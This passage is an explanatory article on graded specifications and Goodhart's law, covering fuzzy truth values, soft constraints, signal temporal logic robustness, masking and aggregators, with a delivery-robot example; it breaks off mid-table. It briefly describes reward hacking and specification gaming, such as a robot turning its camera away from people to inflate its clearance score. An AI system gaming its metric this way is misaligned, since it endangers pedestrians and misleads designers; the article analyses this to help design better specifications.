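# Goodhart's law and graded specifications: what happens when optimizers maximize degrees of satisfaction

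## What is a degree-of-satisfaction score, and why would Goodhart's law apply to it?

A graded specification is a set of requirements that returns a number measuring how well a behaviour meets them, whereas an ordinary specification returns only true or false. This number is the degree of satisfaction, and it usually comes from one of three places: fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true; temporal logic, which can measure the margin by which a moving system keeps or breaks a rule; or soft constraints, which attach a preference or a penalty to each requirement. Engineers often give this number to an optimizer, which is any procedure that searches for the behaviour with the best score.

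Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once somebody optimizes it. The usual examples are exam results, sales quotas and hand-written rewards for machine-learning systems. It is less obvious that the law applies to graded specifications, because their scores come from a formal definition of the requirement rather than a convenient statistic.

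### Why engineers want a number

Suppose a rule says that a quantity x must not exceed a limit c. Donzé and Maler (2010) pointed out in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* that a yes-or-no verdict treats a value just above c the same as one far above it. Such a verdict also doesn't distinguish an event that misses its deadline by a moment from one that comes hours late or never. These differences matter because sensors are noisy and the limits themselves are often estimates. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) drew two signals that both obey the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One of them barely obeys it, and a bounded amount of noise makes it fail.

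The missing information matters more to a search than to a human inspector. Rizk, Batt and colleagues, who fit models of biological systems to desired behaviour, observed that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how far a model is from satisfying a property or which way to move. Hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the ones that help, has no basis for choosing among nearby candidates if the verdict on all of them is "false". *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a car whose speed must stay below 120 from time 0 to time 30. Two test drives that obey the rule get the same verdict, but their margins differ if one comes closer to 120, and a tester looking for a failure should continue from that one.

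### Fuzzy truth values and soft constraints

A fuzzy truth value is a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true) for a statement that can hold to a degree, such as "the room is warm". Negation turns a into 1 − a. For "and", fuzzy logic uses a t-norm, a function that combines two truth values into the truth value of their conjunction. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, give the conditions: order and grouping make no difference, raising an input never lowers the result, and T(1, a) = a, so that adding a completely true statement changes nothing. The three best-known t-norms are

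- the minimum, T(a, b) = min(a, b);
- the product, T(a, b) = a · b;
- the Łukasiewicz t-norm, T(a, b) = max(a + b − 1, 0).

All three match ordinary "and" when the inputs are 0 or 1. For values in between, they give different results, and the gap grows with the number of statements. If ten statements each hold to degree 0.9, their conjunction is 0.9 under the minimum, about 0.35 under the product and 0 under Łukasiewicz. A fuzzy score therefore depends on the designer's choice of "and" as well as on the behaviour being scored.

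Van Krieken and colleagues study these functions as a way to train neural networks on logical rules. In their running example, a network is given a picture of two objects. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the first being a chair and 0.95 to the second being part of the first, but only 0.5 to the second being a cushion and 0.1 to it being an armrest. The background rule is that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. Training that increases the rule's truth value can correct the network, for instance by raising its confidence in "cushion", even though nobody has labelled the picture.

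*Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization* (Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2008) illustrates the practical need for soft constraints with a university timetable. No teacher can be in two rooms at once, but teachers would rather not work on Fridays, and the university would like to use its smaller rooms. If the planner makes every wish a strict constraint, there may be no possible timetable. A soft constraint has more than two levels of satisfaction, so the planner can look for the timetable that disappoints people least.

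Defining "least" requires an aggregator, a rule that combines the scores of several requirements into one. In a weighted problem, each constraint i has a weight wᵢ, and the solver looks for the solution with the largest total Σ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is 1 if the constraint holds and 0 if it does not. The worst-case alternative gives each constraint a preference between 0 and 1 and scores the solution by the smallest one. Rossi and colleagues illustrate this with a plan for lunch and a swim. Fish with red wine rates 0.8, fish at one o'clock rates 0.8, and lunch at one followed by a swim at three rates 1, so that plan scores 0.8. Meat with white wine rates 0.3, so any plan that includes it scores at most 0.3, whatever the hours.

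Both schemes fit a general pattern described in *Soft constraint processing* (Schiex, 2005). Each constraint assigns a level of violation to a candidate solution, and an operator combines the levels. Using addition as the operator gives the weighted problem, and using the minimum gives the worst-case problem. Schiex also reserves a top level for forbidden solutions, and combining any level with it gives the top level again. A designer can therefore keep some requirements absolute in a score that otherwise trades preferences off against each other.

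### Signal temporal logic and a delivery robot

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. A signal is the record of those quantities, such as a robot's position and speed at a series of moments. A predicate is the smallest testable part of a specification, such as "speed is below 2 m/s". STL combines predicates using "not", "and" and "or", along with temporal operators: "always" (at every moment in some time window), "eventually" (at least one moment in the window) and "until" (one condition holds up to the moment when another begins).

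Consider a robot that carries parcels through a building. Its specification has three requirements:

- always stay more than 1 m from people;
- always keep below 2 m/s;
- eventually come within 0.5 m of the goal.

The robustness margin of a trajectory is the signed amount by which it meets (positive) or misses (negative) an STL requirement. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *GradSTL*, give the standard rules, which work from the predicates upwards:

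- a predicate f(x) > c has the margin f(x) − c, so "speed below 2" has the margin 2 − speed;
- "not" flips the sign;
- "and" takes the minimum of the two margins, and "or" takes the maximum;
- "always" takes the minimum over the time window, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

The temporal rules follow from the logical ones, since "always" is an "and" over moments and "eventually" is an "or" over moments. Donzé and Maler reach the same rules another way. They write true as +1 and false as −1, which turns the operations of ordinary logic into minimums, maximums and changes of sign. They then replace each predicate's +1 or −1 with its real-valued margin and leave the rest of the formula unchanged, so it returns a degree of satisfaction instead of true or false.

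Here is one trajectory, P, at three moments, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. The margin is in brackets after each measurement.

| Moment | Distance to nearest person | Speed | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 (1.0) | 1.2 (0.8) | 3.0 (−2.5) |
| 2 | 1.2 (0.2) | 1.7 (0.3) | 1.1 (−0.6) |
| 3 | 1.6 (0.6) | 0.9 (1.1) | 0.4 (0.1) |
| Whole trajectory | minimum: 0.2 | minimum: 0.3 | maximum: 0.1 |

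P's margins are 0.2 for clearance, 0.3 for speed and 0.1 for the goal. "And" takes the smallest margin, so P scores 0.1. Trajectory Q never exceeds 0.5 m/s and gets within 0.1 m of the goal, but it passes one person at a distance of 0.9 m. Trajectory R also passes someone at 0.9 m, reaches a top speed of 2.1 m/s and gets no closer than 0.6 m to the goal.

| Trajectory | Clearance | Speed | Goal | Minimum | Meets the specification? |
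|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
| Q | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | no |
| R | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | no |

The minimum correctly ranks P first, but it gives Q and R the same score, although Q breaks one rule and R breaks all three. Other aggregators would separate Q and R, but they have a drawback when surpluses can offset failures.

### What the score guarantees

Unlike most scores, STL margins are sound, meaning that a positive margin implies that the behaviour meets the specification and a negative margin implies that it does not. Fainekos and Pappas proved this property for a close relative of STL. A margin of exactly zero is inconclusive, because the signal lies on the boundary and the margin doesn't show whether the boundary itself satisfies the specification. Fuzzy truth values and weighted totals have no such sign, so someone must pick a cutoff before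 a truth value of 0.7 can count as a pass or a fail.

If a trajectory has an STL margin of r, any other trajectory whose predicate quantities differ from it by less than |r| at every moment gets the same verdict. For example, P will still pass if its clearance, speed and distance to the goal each shift by less than 0.1. This guarantee is a good reason to prefer a larger margin when disturbances are likely.

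The guarantee has limits that affect what an optimizer does with the score. One is that the recursive rules give only a cautious estimate of the disturbance a signal can tolerate. Fainekos and Pappas consider a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the intervals cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction. But the rules score each interval separately, and the signal is only 1 away from the nearest edge of each, so they return 1. In a more extreme case, no signal can violate the requirement "at least 0 or at most 0", yet the rules return 0 for a signal at 0.

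The basic margin also does not measure timing. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must eventually be positive within a window. One is positive for much of the window, one has a single short spike, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. All three get the same margin because they reach the same peak. Donzé and Maler therefore add a separate measure of robustness in time. This gives a designer several sound scores to choose from, and they can rank behaviours differently.

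Finally, the minimum and maximum are awkward for methods that follow gradients, so practitioners often replace them with smooth approximations. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) note in *STLCG++* that the approximation may no longer be sound. Chevallier and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that their differentiable version is still sound.

### What people do with the score

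Kapoor and colleagues list trajectory optimization, deep learning and control synthesis among the uses of STL margins. In trajectory optimization, a planner adjusts a path step by step to increase the margin. In deep learning, the margin, or a fuzzy truth value, becomes part of the loss function that training minimizes. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, can use the margin as the reward. Researchers proposed this in 2016 as a remedy for reward hacking, where a system collects reward without doing the task.

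Falsification instead minimizes the margin, searching for inputs that make a system violate its specification. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe, the program proposes an input, simulates the system, computes the margin and uses all the results so far to choose the next input. It stops when a margin falls below zero or when it reaches its limit on simulations. Because the score is sound, a negative margin means that the simulated system violated its specification, which is all the tester wants to find. A poorly designed score can make the search miss failures, but it can't produce a false one. Soundness gives less protection to someone who maximizes the margin, because a positive margin is only part of what they want from a delivery robot.

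### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity in an economy tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the more familiar generalization that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

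Goodhart's law can apply to an STL margin even though the margin is sound. The law concerns proxies, measurable quantities that people optimize in place of what they want. A proxy normally tracks the goal only by correlation, whereas a positive STL margin is proven to mean that the specification is satisfied. But the proof covers only the margin's sign, while an optimizer works on its size. The sign cannot rank candidates that all fail, and once a candidate passes, the optimizer keeps enlarging the margin for as long as it runs. The specification is also a proxy, since people ask for a clearance of 1 m because they want pedestrians to be safe and not alarmed. Finally, the margin describes only the recorded signal. Chevallier and colleagues observe that the choice of sampling times alone can make a constraint true or false of the same underlying motion, so a robot that brushes past somebody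 between two samples can keep a positive score.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained AI system does not fully satisfy its learning objective, and that this objective is at best a proxy for the true one. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extends Goodhart's law from artificial rewards to written regulations, arguing that it appears wherever people codify rules. A graded specification is a codified rule with a score attached, so on that view the law would apply to it too.

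Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law and warn that they often occur together. In their model, the goal G and the proxy M are both functions of the state of the world. A regulator cannot observe G, so it keeps only the states in which M is above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

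Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the score M is the goal G plus noise, because choosing a high M also tends to choose high noise. If the goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out, a candidate that scores 2 units above average is on average only 1 unit better on the goal. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of ten thousand simulated robot paths will tend to pick one whose clearance the simulator overestimated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct the estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both can be right, because the planner can learn to expect a true value lower than the score, but an inexact score still won't always rank the best path first.

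In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the system into states where the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. The designer may have fitted too simple a model to ordinary cases, or the world may work differently at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Among everyday routes, more clearance probably means calmer pedestrians. But the robot may get the most clearance by waiting to deliver the parcel until three in the morning, when the building is empty.

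Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a quantity that was informative only while people left it alone. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses a wind model to site windmills and forgets that many windmills slow the wind. The most direct form is setting the metric itself, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. A robot that can turn its own camera could similarly raise its measured clearance margin by pointing the camera away from people.

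Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. A contractor whose fee depends on the robot's average margin has a similar reason to run it in empty corridors. Reinforcement learning on a graded specification arguably belongs here too, if a learned policy counts as an agent, because the designer rewards the learner according to the metric and the learner finds its own way to raise it. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the damage from any of the four kinds of Goodhart effect depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy.

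## What does a score hide when it reports only the worst requirement?

The delivery robot's trajectories Q and R tie at −0.1 because of masking. Masking, also called shadowing, happens when one requirement determines a combined score, so the score doesn't respond to some of the others. In Q, the poor clearance masks the good speed and goal margins.

### How the minimum masks other requirements

Q's margins are −0.1 for clearance, 1.5 for speed and 0.4 for the goal. If the robot passes the person 5 cm further away, the clearance margin and the score both rise to −0.05. If the robot slows down instead, the speed margin rises but the score stays at −0.1. The derivative of the minimum is 1 with respect to the lowest margin and 0 with respect to the others. The score also stays at −0.1 if the speed and goal margins fall, as long as neither drops below −0.1. If both fall to −0.1, Q becomes R and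 the score is unchanged.

R is also a bad place to start a search. Its three margins are all −0.1, so only a change that improves all three raises the score. If each adjustment to the path affects a single margin, hill climbing will find no adjustment that raises the score.

The temporal operators mask in the same way. Trajectory P has nine margins in its table, and its score of 0.1 is one of them, the goal margin at moment 3. Van Krieken and colleagues call a function single-passing if at most one of its inputs has a nonzero derivative, and they prove that any composition of single-passing functions is also single-passing. An STL formula combines its predicates with minimums, maximums and changes of sign, which are all single-passing. So however long the formula or the recording, a small change to any predicate value except one does not change the score.

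The problem is worst when the robot cannot improve the lowest margin. Suppose a locked door keeps it at least 5 m from the goal. The goal margin, and therefore the score, is then at most −4.5. The clearance margin can't fall below −1, because nobody can be less than 0 m away, so the clearance rule no longer affects the score. A run in which the robot hits someone can score as well as one in which it keeps its distance. The speed rule has no effect until the robot exceeds 6.5 m/s. If the robot could get 10 cm closer to the goal by pushing through a group of people, that run would score higher than a careful one.

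### What a positive minimum still proves

Masking doesn't affect soundness, because a positive minimum means every margin is positive. It therefore doesn't matter to someone who uses the score only to check whether all the requirements are met.

Taking the minimum discards information that could help rank behaviours, which creates ties among passing behaviours as well as failing ones. For example, P, with margins of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, gets the same score as a run with margins of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.1. Ties among failing behaviours are probably more serious for a search, because a search usually begins with candidates that all fail.

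There are good reasons to accept this loss. Dubois and Fortemps (1999), in *Computing improved optimal solutions to max-min flexible constraint satisfaction problems*, defend the minimum for soft constraints. They compare a very low degree to a veto, which no majority of other opinions can overrule. The minimum also stays the same if a designer accidentally repeats a constraint, whereas a sum would count it twice. And computing the minimum requires only knowing which of two degrees is larger, not by how much. But Dubois and Fortemps point out that using the minimum relies on the strong assumption that a single scale measures every preference. STL margins often violate this assumption because they come in metres, metres per second and whatever other units the predicates use.

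### The scale problem

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a rule for a car: whenever the engine exceeds 4000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the speed must exceed 20. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", and "or" takes the maximum, so the margin at each moment is

max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20).

To violate the rule, a tester must make both terms negative at once. Suppose the engine is at 3000 rpm and the speed is 60. The terms are 1000 and 40, so the margin is 1000. Braking to a speed of 15 lowers the second term to −5, so one of the two terms is now negative, but the margin is still 1000. At a speed of 60, the second term affects the margin only once the engine passes 3960 rpm.

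If we measure engine speed in revolutions per hour instead, the limit becomes 240,000 and the first term becomes 60,000. At a speed of 60, the second term now matters only when the engine is within 40 revolutions per hour of the limit, which is less than 1 rpm. The search has become harder, even though the car and the rule are the same. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. They say that replacing the maximum and minimum with addition and multiplication doesn't solve it, and they doubt that any fixed set of operators would.

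To measure the effect, they took simulated systems from the falsification literature, multiplied one output by a power of ten, and adjusted the constants in each specification so that its meaning stayed the same. They then compared their own method, described below, with Breach, an established falsification tool. Both used the same hill-climbing algorithm, and each had 30 attempts per specification.

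The table gives the average number of successes out of 30 for two groups of five specifications. In the first group, a car's speed must stay below some limit and its engine below 4780 rpm. In the second, an engine's air-to-fuel ratio must stay close to a reference value while the controller is in a certain mode.

| Specification | Rescaling | Breach | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
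| Speed and engine limits | speed ÷ 100 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| | none | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| | speed × 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| | speed × 1000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |
| Air–fuel mixture | none | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| | deviation × 10 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| | deviation × 100 | 5.2 | 17.0 |
| | deviation × 1000 | 4.8 | 15.0 |

Changing only the unit of speed takes Breach from almost always succeeding to almost always failing on the speed and engine limits. Dividing the speed by 100 makes the speed margin the smaller one, so the minimum follows the speed, and the car can break the speed limit. Multiplying the speed by 10 or more leaves the engine margin smaller for much of the search. Breach then searches for a way to push the engine past 4780 rpm, which this simulated car cannot do.

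Putting all the margins on a similar scale before combining them doesn't always help. Multiplying the speed by 10 roughly does this, since it turns a limit of about 135 into one of about 1350, compared with 4780 for the engine. But it cut Breach's average from 11.2 successes to 0.4. Similar scales are little help if the lowest margin belongs to a requirement that the search can't influence enough, as with the delivery robot's locked door.

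### Working on one requirement at a time

Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the margins. They treat the choice of requirement as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide the available plays between trying out slot machines with unknown payouts and using the one that has paid best. The two parts of the specification correspond to the machines. In each round, the algorithm picks one part and uses hill climbing to lower its margin, ignoring the other part.

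The reward is the hill-climbing gain, the fraction of a part's starting margin that the search has removed so far. If the search has lowered the speed margin from 50 to 20, the gain is 0.6. If it has lowered the engine margin from 1000 to 900, the gain is 0.1. The units cancel, so switching from minutes to hours doesn't affect the choice. The better of their two versions adds a bonus for parts the search has rarely tried, so that a slow start doesn't rule a part out for good.

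An "and" fails if either part fails, so the algorithm can search for each failure separately. An "or" fails only when both parts fail at the same moment, so the algorithm measures each part only at moments when the other fails. For the car rule, it would try to lower the speed using only the moments when the engine is above 4000 rpm. This works if each part is fairly easy to falsify alone. If the engine never passes 4000 rpm, the algorithm has no moments at which to measure the speed.

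The method's average stays between 27.6 and 29.4 on the speed and engine limits, whatever the unit. It also found more violations than Breach, and faster, on 60 other specifications that nobody had rescaled. Masking therefore has causes beyond badly chosen units. However, the method handles only specifications with two parts.

### Meeting several requirements at once

A tester needs only one of several requirements to fail, but a designer needs a behaviour that meets them all. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't cover the designer's problem. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (Sato, Waga and Hasuo, 2020) addresses it, using the example of breaking in a new car. The car must reach third gear within 30 seconds while the engine stays at or below 2400 rpm and the speed at or below 60. These requirements conflict because a car normally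 reaches a higher gear by going faster.

They give the margins of three candidate drives. The last column shows the score under their own method, for which lower is better.

| Drive | Engine | Speed | Gear | Minimum | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full brake, no throttle | 1400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| Moderate throttle, no brake | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 5 |
| A third drive | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | 8 |

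The parked car ranks first when the score is the minimum. The second drive meets two requirements and exceeds the engine limit by only 9 rpm, but its score of −9 is lower than the parked car's −2. A car can miss third gear by at most 2 but can exceed the engine limit by hundreds of rpm, so failing the gear requirement completely lowers the score less than slightly exceeding the engine limit.

Sato and colleagues replace the margins with rankings. They choose one requirement as the objective and treat the rest as constraints. In each generation, the algorithm ranks the candidates by how many constraints they break and by how badly they break each one, then adds up each candidate's ranks. A surplus on a constraint doesn't improve a candidate's rank, so the parked car's speed margin of 59.9 counts the same as a margin of 2. If at least one candidate meets all the constraints, the algorithm also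 ranks the candidates on the objective and adds that rank. With engine speed as the objective, the second drive in the example ranks best overall.

Ranks have no units, but adding them lets a good rank on one requirement offset a bad rank on another. Sato and colleagues limit this problem by using the ranks only to guide the search. The algorithm still accepts a solution only if its smallest margin is positive, so every accepted solution meets all the requirements.

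Each method ran 20 times per task, with a limit of 600 seconds per run. With the engine limit at 2400 rpm, Breach succeeded 4 times, or 7 times with a different implementation of its hill climber. The new method succeeded 19 times with the best choice of objective and 6 times with the worst. At 2300 rpm, both versions of Breach failed every time, while the new method succeeded 9 times with the best choice and never with the worst. Most of Breach's failed runs ended before the time limit because the score had stopped changing. The gear margin had become the lowest, and the search could not easily raise it.

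The gap between the best and worst choices is a weakness, because a designer must choose the objective in advance. Sato and colleagues suggest picking the requirement that looks hardest to meet. In the two harder versions of the task, the best choice was the engine limit and the worst was the gear.

### Training a network on its least true statement

The same defect appears when people train neural networks on fuzzy logic. Van Krieken and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave their network the correct labels for only 1% of the pictures, and for the rest it had rules such as "if two pictures both show a zero, they show the same digit". Such a rule applies to every pair of pictures, so an aggregator must combine the truth values for all the pairs into one.

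If the aggregator is the minimum, training corrects the network on only one pair of pictures per rule. A batch of 64 pictures contains 4096 ordered pairs, and the computer must evaluate all of them to find that one. This is wasteful, but the choice of pair may be the bigger problem. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of the rule "all ravens are black" and a raven covered in red paint. If the network correctly recognizes the bird as a red raven, the rule has its lowest truth value for that bird. Training then corrects the network only on that bird, even though the network classified it correctly and the bird is an exception to the rule.

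The best alternative in this experiment was the log-product, which sums the logarithms of the truth values. Its derivative with respect to a truth value x is 1/x, so a pair with truth value 0.1 gets a derivative of 10 and a pair with truth value 0.9 gets about 1.1. Every pair contributes to the gradient, and pairs with lower truth values contribute more.

Van Krieken and colleagues gave the logical rules a weight of 10 in training and varied only the aggregator. The network's accuracy on new digits was 96.3% with the log-product and 86.6% with the minimum. A network trained only on the labelled pictures, without the rules, reached 95.2%, so adding correct rules through the minimum made the network considerably worse. For the "if" part of the rules, 96% of the total correction went in the right direction under the log-product, but only 45% did under the minimum.

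This result doesn't hold for every use of the minimum. In another experiment, van Krieken and colleagues based all the operators on the minimum and gave the rules a weight of 1, and accuracy was 95.3%, about the same as with no logic. The Łukasiewicz aggregator did worse than the minimum, reaching 78.2%, but for a different reason. Its derivative is zero unless the truth values average more than (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of cases, so with a large batch it usually provides no correction.

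The raven example suggests a general danger in taking the minimum of many measurements. The lowest of several thousand values is more likely than the others to be an exception or an error. If the delivery robot records its distance to people a thousand times and one reading is far too low, that reading sets the clearance margin for the whole trajectory.

### The drowning effect

Researchers on fuzzy constraints had described masking long before these experiments. Their standard method, maximin, chooses the solution whose lowest constraint score is highest. Dubois, Fargier and Prade called the resulting ranking "very coarse" in *Refinements of the maximin approach to decision-making in fuzzy environment* (1996). The problem is usually called the drowning effect because one poorly satisfied constraint "drowns" many highly satisfied ones, as *Filtering Algorithms for the Multiset Ordering Constraint*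 (2009) explains.

A solution is Pareto-optimal if no other solution is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. Dubois and Fortemps argue that any reasonable choice should be Pareto-optimal, but a maximin choice may not be. If Q and R were the only trajectories available, maximin would accept either, even though Q equals R on clearance and is better on speed and the goal.

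Discrimin is one of two ways they discuss to break such ties. It removes the constraints on which two solutions score equally, then compares each solution's lowest score on the rest. Q and R have the same clearance margin, so discrimin removes the clearance constraint. The smallest remaining margin is 0.4 for Q and −0.1 for R, so Q wins.

Leximin sorts each solution's degrees from lowest to highest and compares the two lists position by position. The first position at which they differ decides the comparison. The sorted lists are

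- Q: −0.1, 0.4, 1.5
- R: −0.1, −0.1, −0.1

The lists agree in the first position and differ in the second, where 0.4 beats −0.1, so Q wins again.

Discrimin and leximin can disagree about whether two trajectories are comparable. Suppose trajectory S has margins of 0.3 for clearance, −0.1 for speed and 0.2 for the goal. Q and S differ on all three requirements, so discrimin removes none of them. Both minimums are −0.1, so discrimin ranks neither trajectory above the other. Leximin sorts S's margins into −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and ranks Q higher. It treats Q's clearance failure and S's speeding as equivalent, because sorting discards which requirement each number came from. *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin* (Fortemps and Pirlot, 2004) sets out a common system of axioms for all three procedures, so a designer can choose between them by deciding which axioms fit the problem.

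Dubois and Fortemps also show how these refinements help when a bottleneck fixes the score. In their example, job A must finish before jobs B and C can start. Each job should ideally last 4 hours and must last more than 2. B should ideally finish by hour 4 and C by hour 6, and both must finish before hour 8. The requirements on A and B limit the minimum satisfaction to ½, which is reached only if each lasts 3 hours. C can then last anywhere from 3 to 4 hours without changing the minimum, so maximin does not distinguish between these durations. Discrimin and leximin both select 3.5 hours, which gives C's duration and finishing time a satisfaction of ¾ each.

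To find this schedule, you maximize the minimum, fix the constraints that prevent it from rising further, and repeat the process on the rest. That means solving a series of problems instead of one. Leximin also compares lists instead of producing a single number, so gradient-based methods can't use it directly. A partial workaround comes from a proof, cited by Dubois and Fortemps, that for certain families of t-norms that approach the minimum, the best solutions approach the leximin solution. The proof requires a convex set of solutions, in which any mixture of two available solutions is also available.

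### What leximin and discrimin leave unsolved

If one option has a strictly higher minimum than another, discrimin and leximin also prefer it. They therefore still rank Sato and colleagues' parked car first, because −2 is greater than −9. Like the minimum, they also depend on the choice of units. Suppose trajectory T has a clearance margin of 0.3 m and a speed margin of 0.2 m/s, trajectory U has 0.25 m and 0.5 m/s, and both have a goal margin of 0.3 m. U ranks higher, with a minimum of 0.25 against 0.2. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour instead, the speed margins become 0.72 and 1.8, and T ranks higher, with a minimum of 0.3 against 0.25.

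Keeping some quantities out of the list can limit this problem. *A lexicographic maximin approach to the selective assessment routing problem* (2022) uses leximin to compare the coverage of different routes but treats duration as a separate objective, so a route with worse coverage can remain an option if it is quicker.

Leximin also looks past the lowest margin only when there is an exact tie, which is rare in measured data. If the lowest margins of two trajectories are 0.10 and 0.11, leximin stops there, even if the difference is sensor noise. *Leximin Approximation* (2023) defines a version for values that contain errors. One solution beats another only if it is substantially higher at some position in the sorted list and no lower at any earlier position. Compare the lists 0.10, 0.90 and 0.11, 0.20 with an allowance of 0.05 for error. Ordinary leximin chooses the second list because of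 the 0.01 difference. The approximate version chooses neither. The second list's lead in the first position is too small to count, and the first list can't win on its much higher second value because its first value is lower.

Even with perfect measurements and a common scale, some of these rankings look wrong. Suppose one run has margins of 0.9 for clearance, 1.2 for speed and 0.1 for the goal, and another has 0.11 for all three. The minimum, discrimin and leximin all rank the second run higher. The second run stops 1 cm closer to the goal, but it passes people at 1.11 m instead of 1.9 m and reaches 1.89 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s. A designer who would choose the first run needs an aggregator that gives some weight to the larger margins, such as a "shadow-lifting" metric, which rises when any requirement improves.

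## What happens when a surplus on one requirement can offset a failure on another?

The mean is the simplest aggregator that gives weight to every margin. It separates Q from R, which tie under the minimum, because Q's good speed and goal margins raise its score. But it also gives Q a score of 0.6 and P only 0.2, although P meets all three requirements and Q does not. Q's speed margin of 1.5 more than makes up for its clearance margin of −0.1. Offsetting a shortfall on one requirement with a surplus on another is called compensation.

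Compensation gives an optimizer a reason to enlarge whichever margin is easiest to enlarge. A robot in a crowded corridor may have no room to keep further from people, but it can always drive more slowly. If the score is the mean of the margins, each 0.1 m/s reduction in speed offsets passing people 10 cm closer. Margin inflation is raising a score this way without better serving the specification's purpose. Whoever asked for a speed below 2 m/s gains little from a robot that crawls, and the people in the corridor lose some of their clearance.

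### Four replacements for the minimum

Several research groups have looked for formulas between the minimum and the mean. Each of their formulas replaces the minimum in "and" and "always". For "or" and "eventually", you negate the margins, apply the new "and", and negate the result. Below, ρᵢ is the margin of requirement i and n is the number of requirements.

Log-sum-exp is a smooth approximation of the minimum:

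−(1/β) · ln Σ exp(−βρᵢ)

The exponential makes low margins dominate the sum, and a larger β brings the result closer to the true minimum. The result is always too low for "and", by at most ln(n)/β, and too high for "or" by up to the same amount. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) point out in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that a formula containing both can therefore get a positive score without being satisfied.

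Their own proposal, arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness, first rescales every signal to lie between −1 and 1. It then uses one of two formulas:

- if every margin is positive, (Π(1 + ρᵢ))^(1/n) − 1;
- otherwise, (1/n) · Σ min(ρᵢ, 0).

If every requirement passes, the score is the geometric mean of the margins, with 1 added to each margin beforehand and subtracted from the result, so margins of 0.2 and 1 give 0.55. If any requirement fails, the score is the average violation, with each satisfied requirement counting as zero. The score is therefore sound, because a surplus on one requirement cannot make the score positive when another fails. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) prints the second formula with max in place of min, which would give failing behaviour a positive score. This is probably a misprint, because the curve plotted in the paper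 matches the original formula.

Varnai and Dimarogonas propose a weighted average in which a margin counts for less the further it lies above the lowest one, ρmin. Let dᵢ = (ρᵢ − ρmin)/|ρmin| be that distance, measured in multiples of the lowest margin, and give each requirement the weight wᵢ = exp(−νdᵢ). The score is then

- Σ wᵢρᵢ / Σ wᵢ if ρmin is positive;
- Σ wᵢ · ρmin · exp(−dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ if ρmin is negative;
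- 0 if ρmin is 0.

In the negative case, every term in the upper sum is negative, so surpluses can shrink a violation but never cancel it. A larger ν brings the score closer to the minimum. The experiments use ν = 3.

The fourth formula comes from Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*. They start from the identity min(x, y) = (x + y − |x − y|)/2, extend it to n margins and soften the subtraction:

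(Σρᵢ − δ · erf(μδ)) / n

Here δ is the gap between the highest and lowest margins, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The score is nearly the mean of the margins when they are close together, but the formula subtracts almost the whole gap when they are far apart. Singh and Saha call this smoothened-summation-subtraction (SSS) and set μ to 0.3. They also replace δ with a smooth approximation, which barely changes the numbers below.

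The next table shows the result of applying each aggregator to the delivery robot's three trajectories. Only the "and" that joins the three requirements changes between rows. The AGM values are not rescaled, but rescaling would change only the numbers, not their signs.

| Aggregator | P (meets all three) | Q (breaks one) | R (breaks all three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
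| Mean | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 1 | −0.90 | −0.69 | −1.20 |
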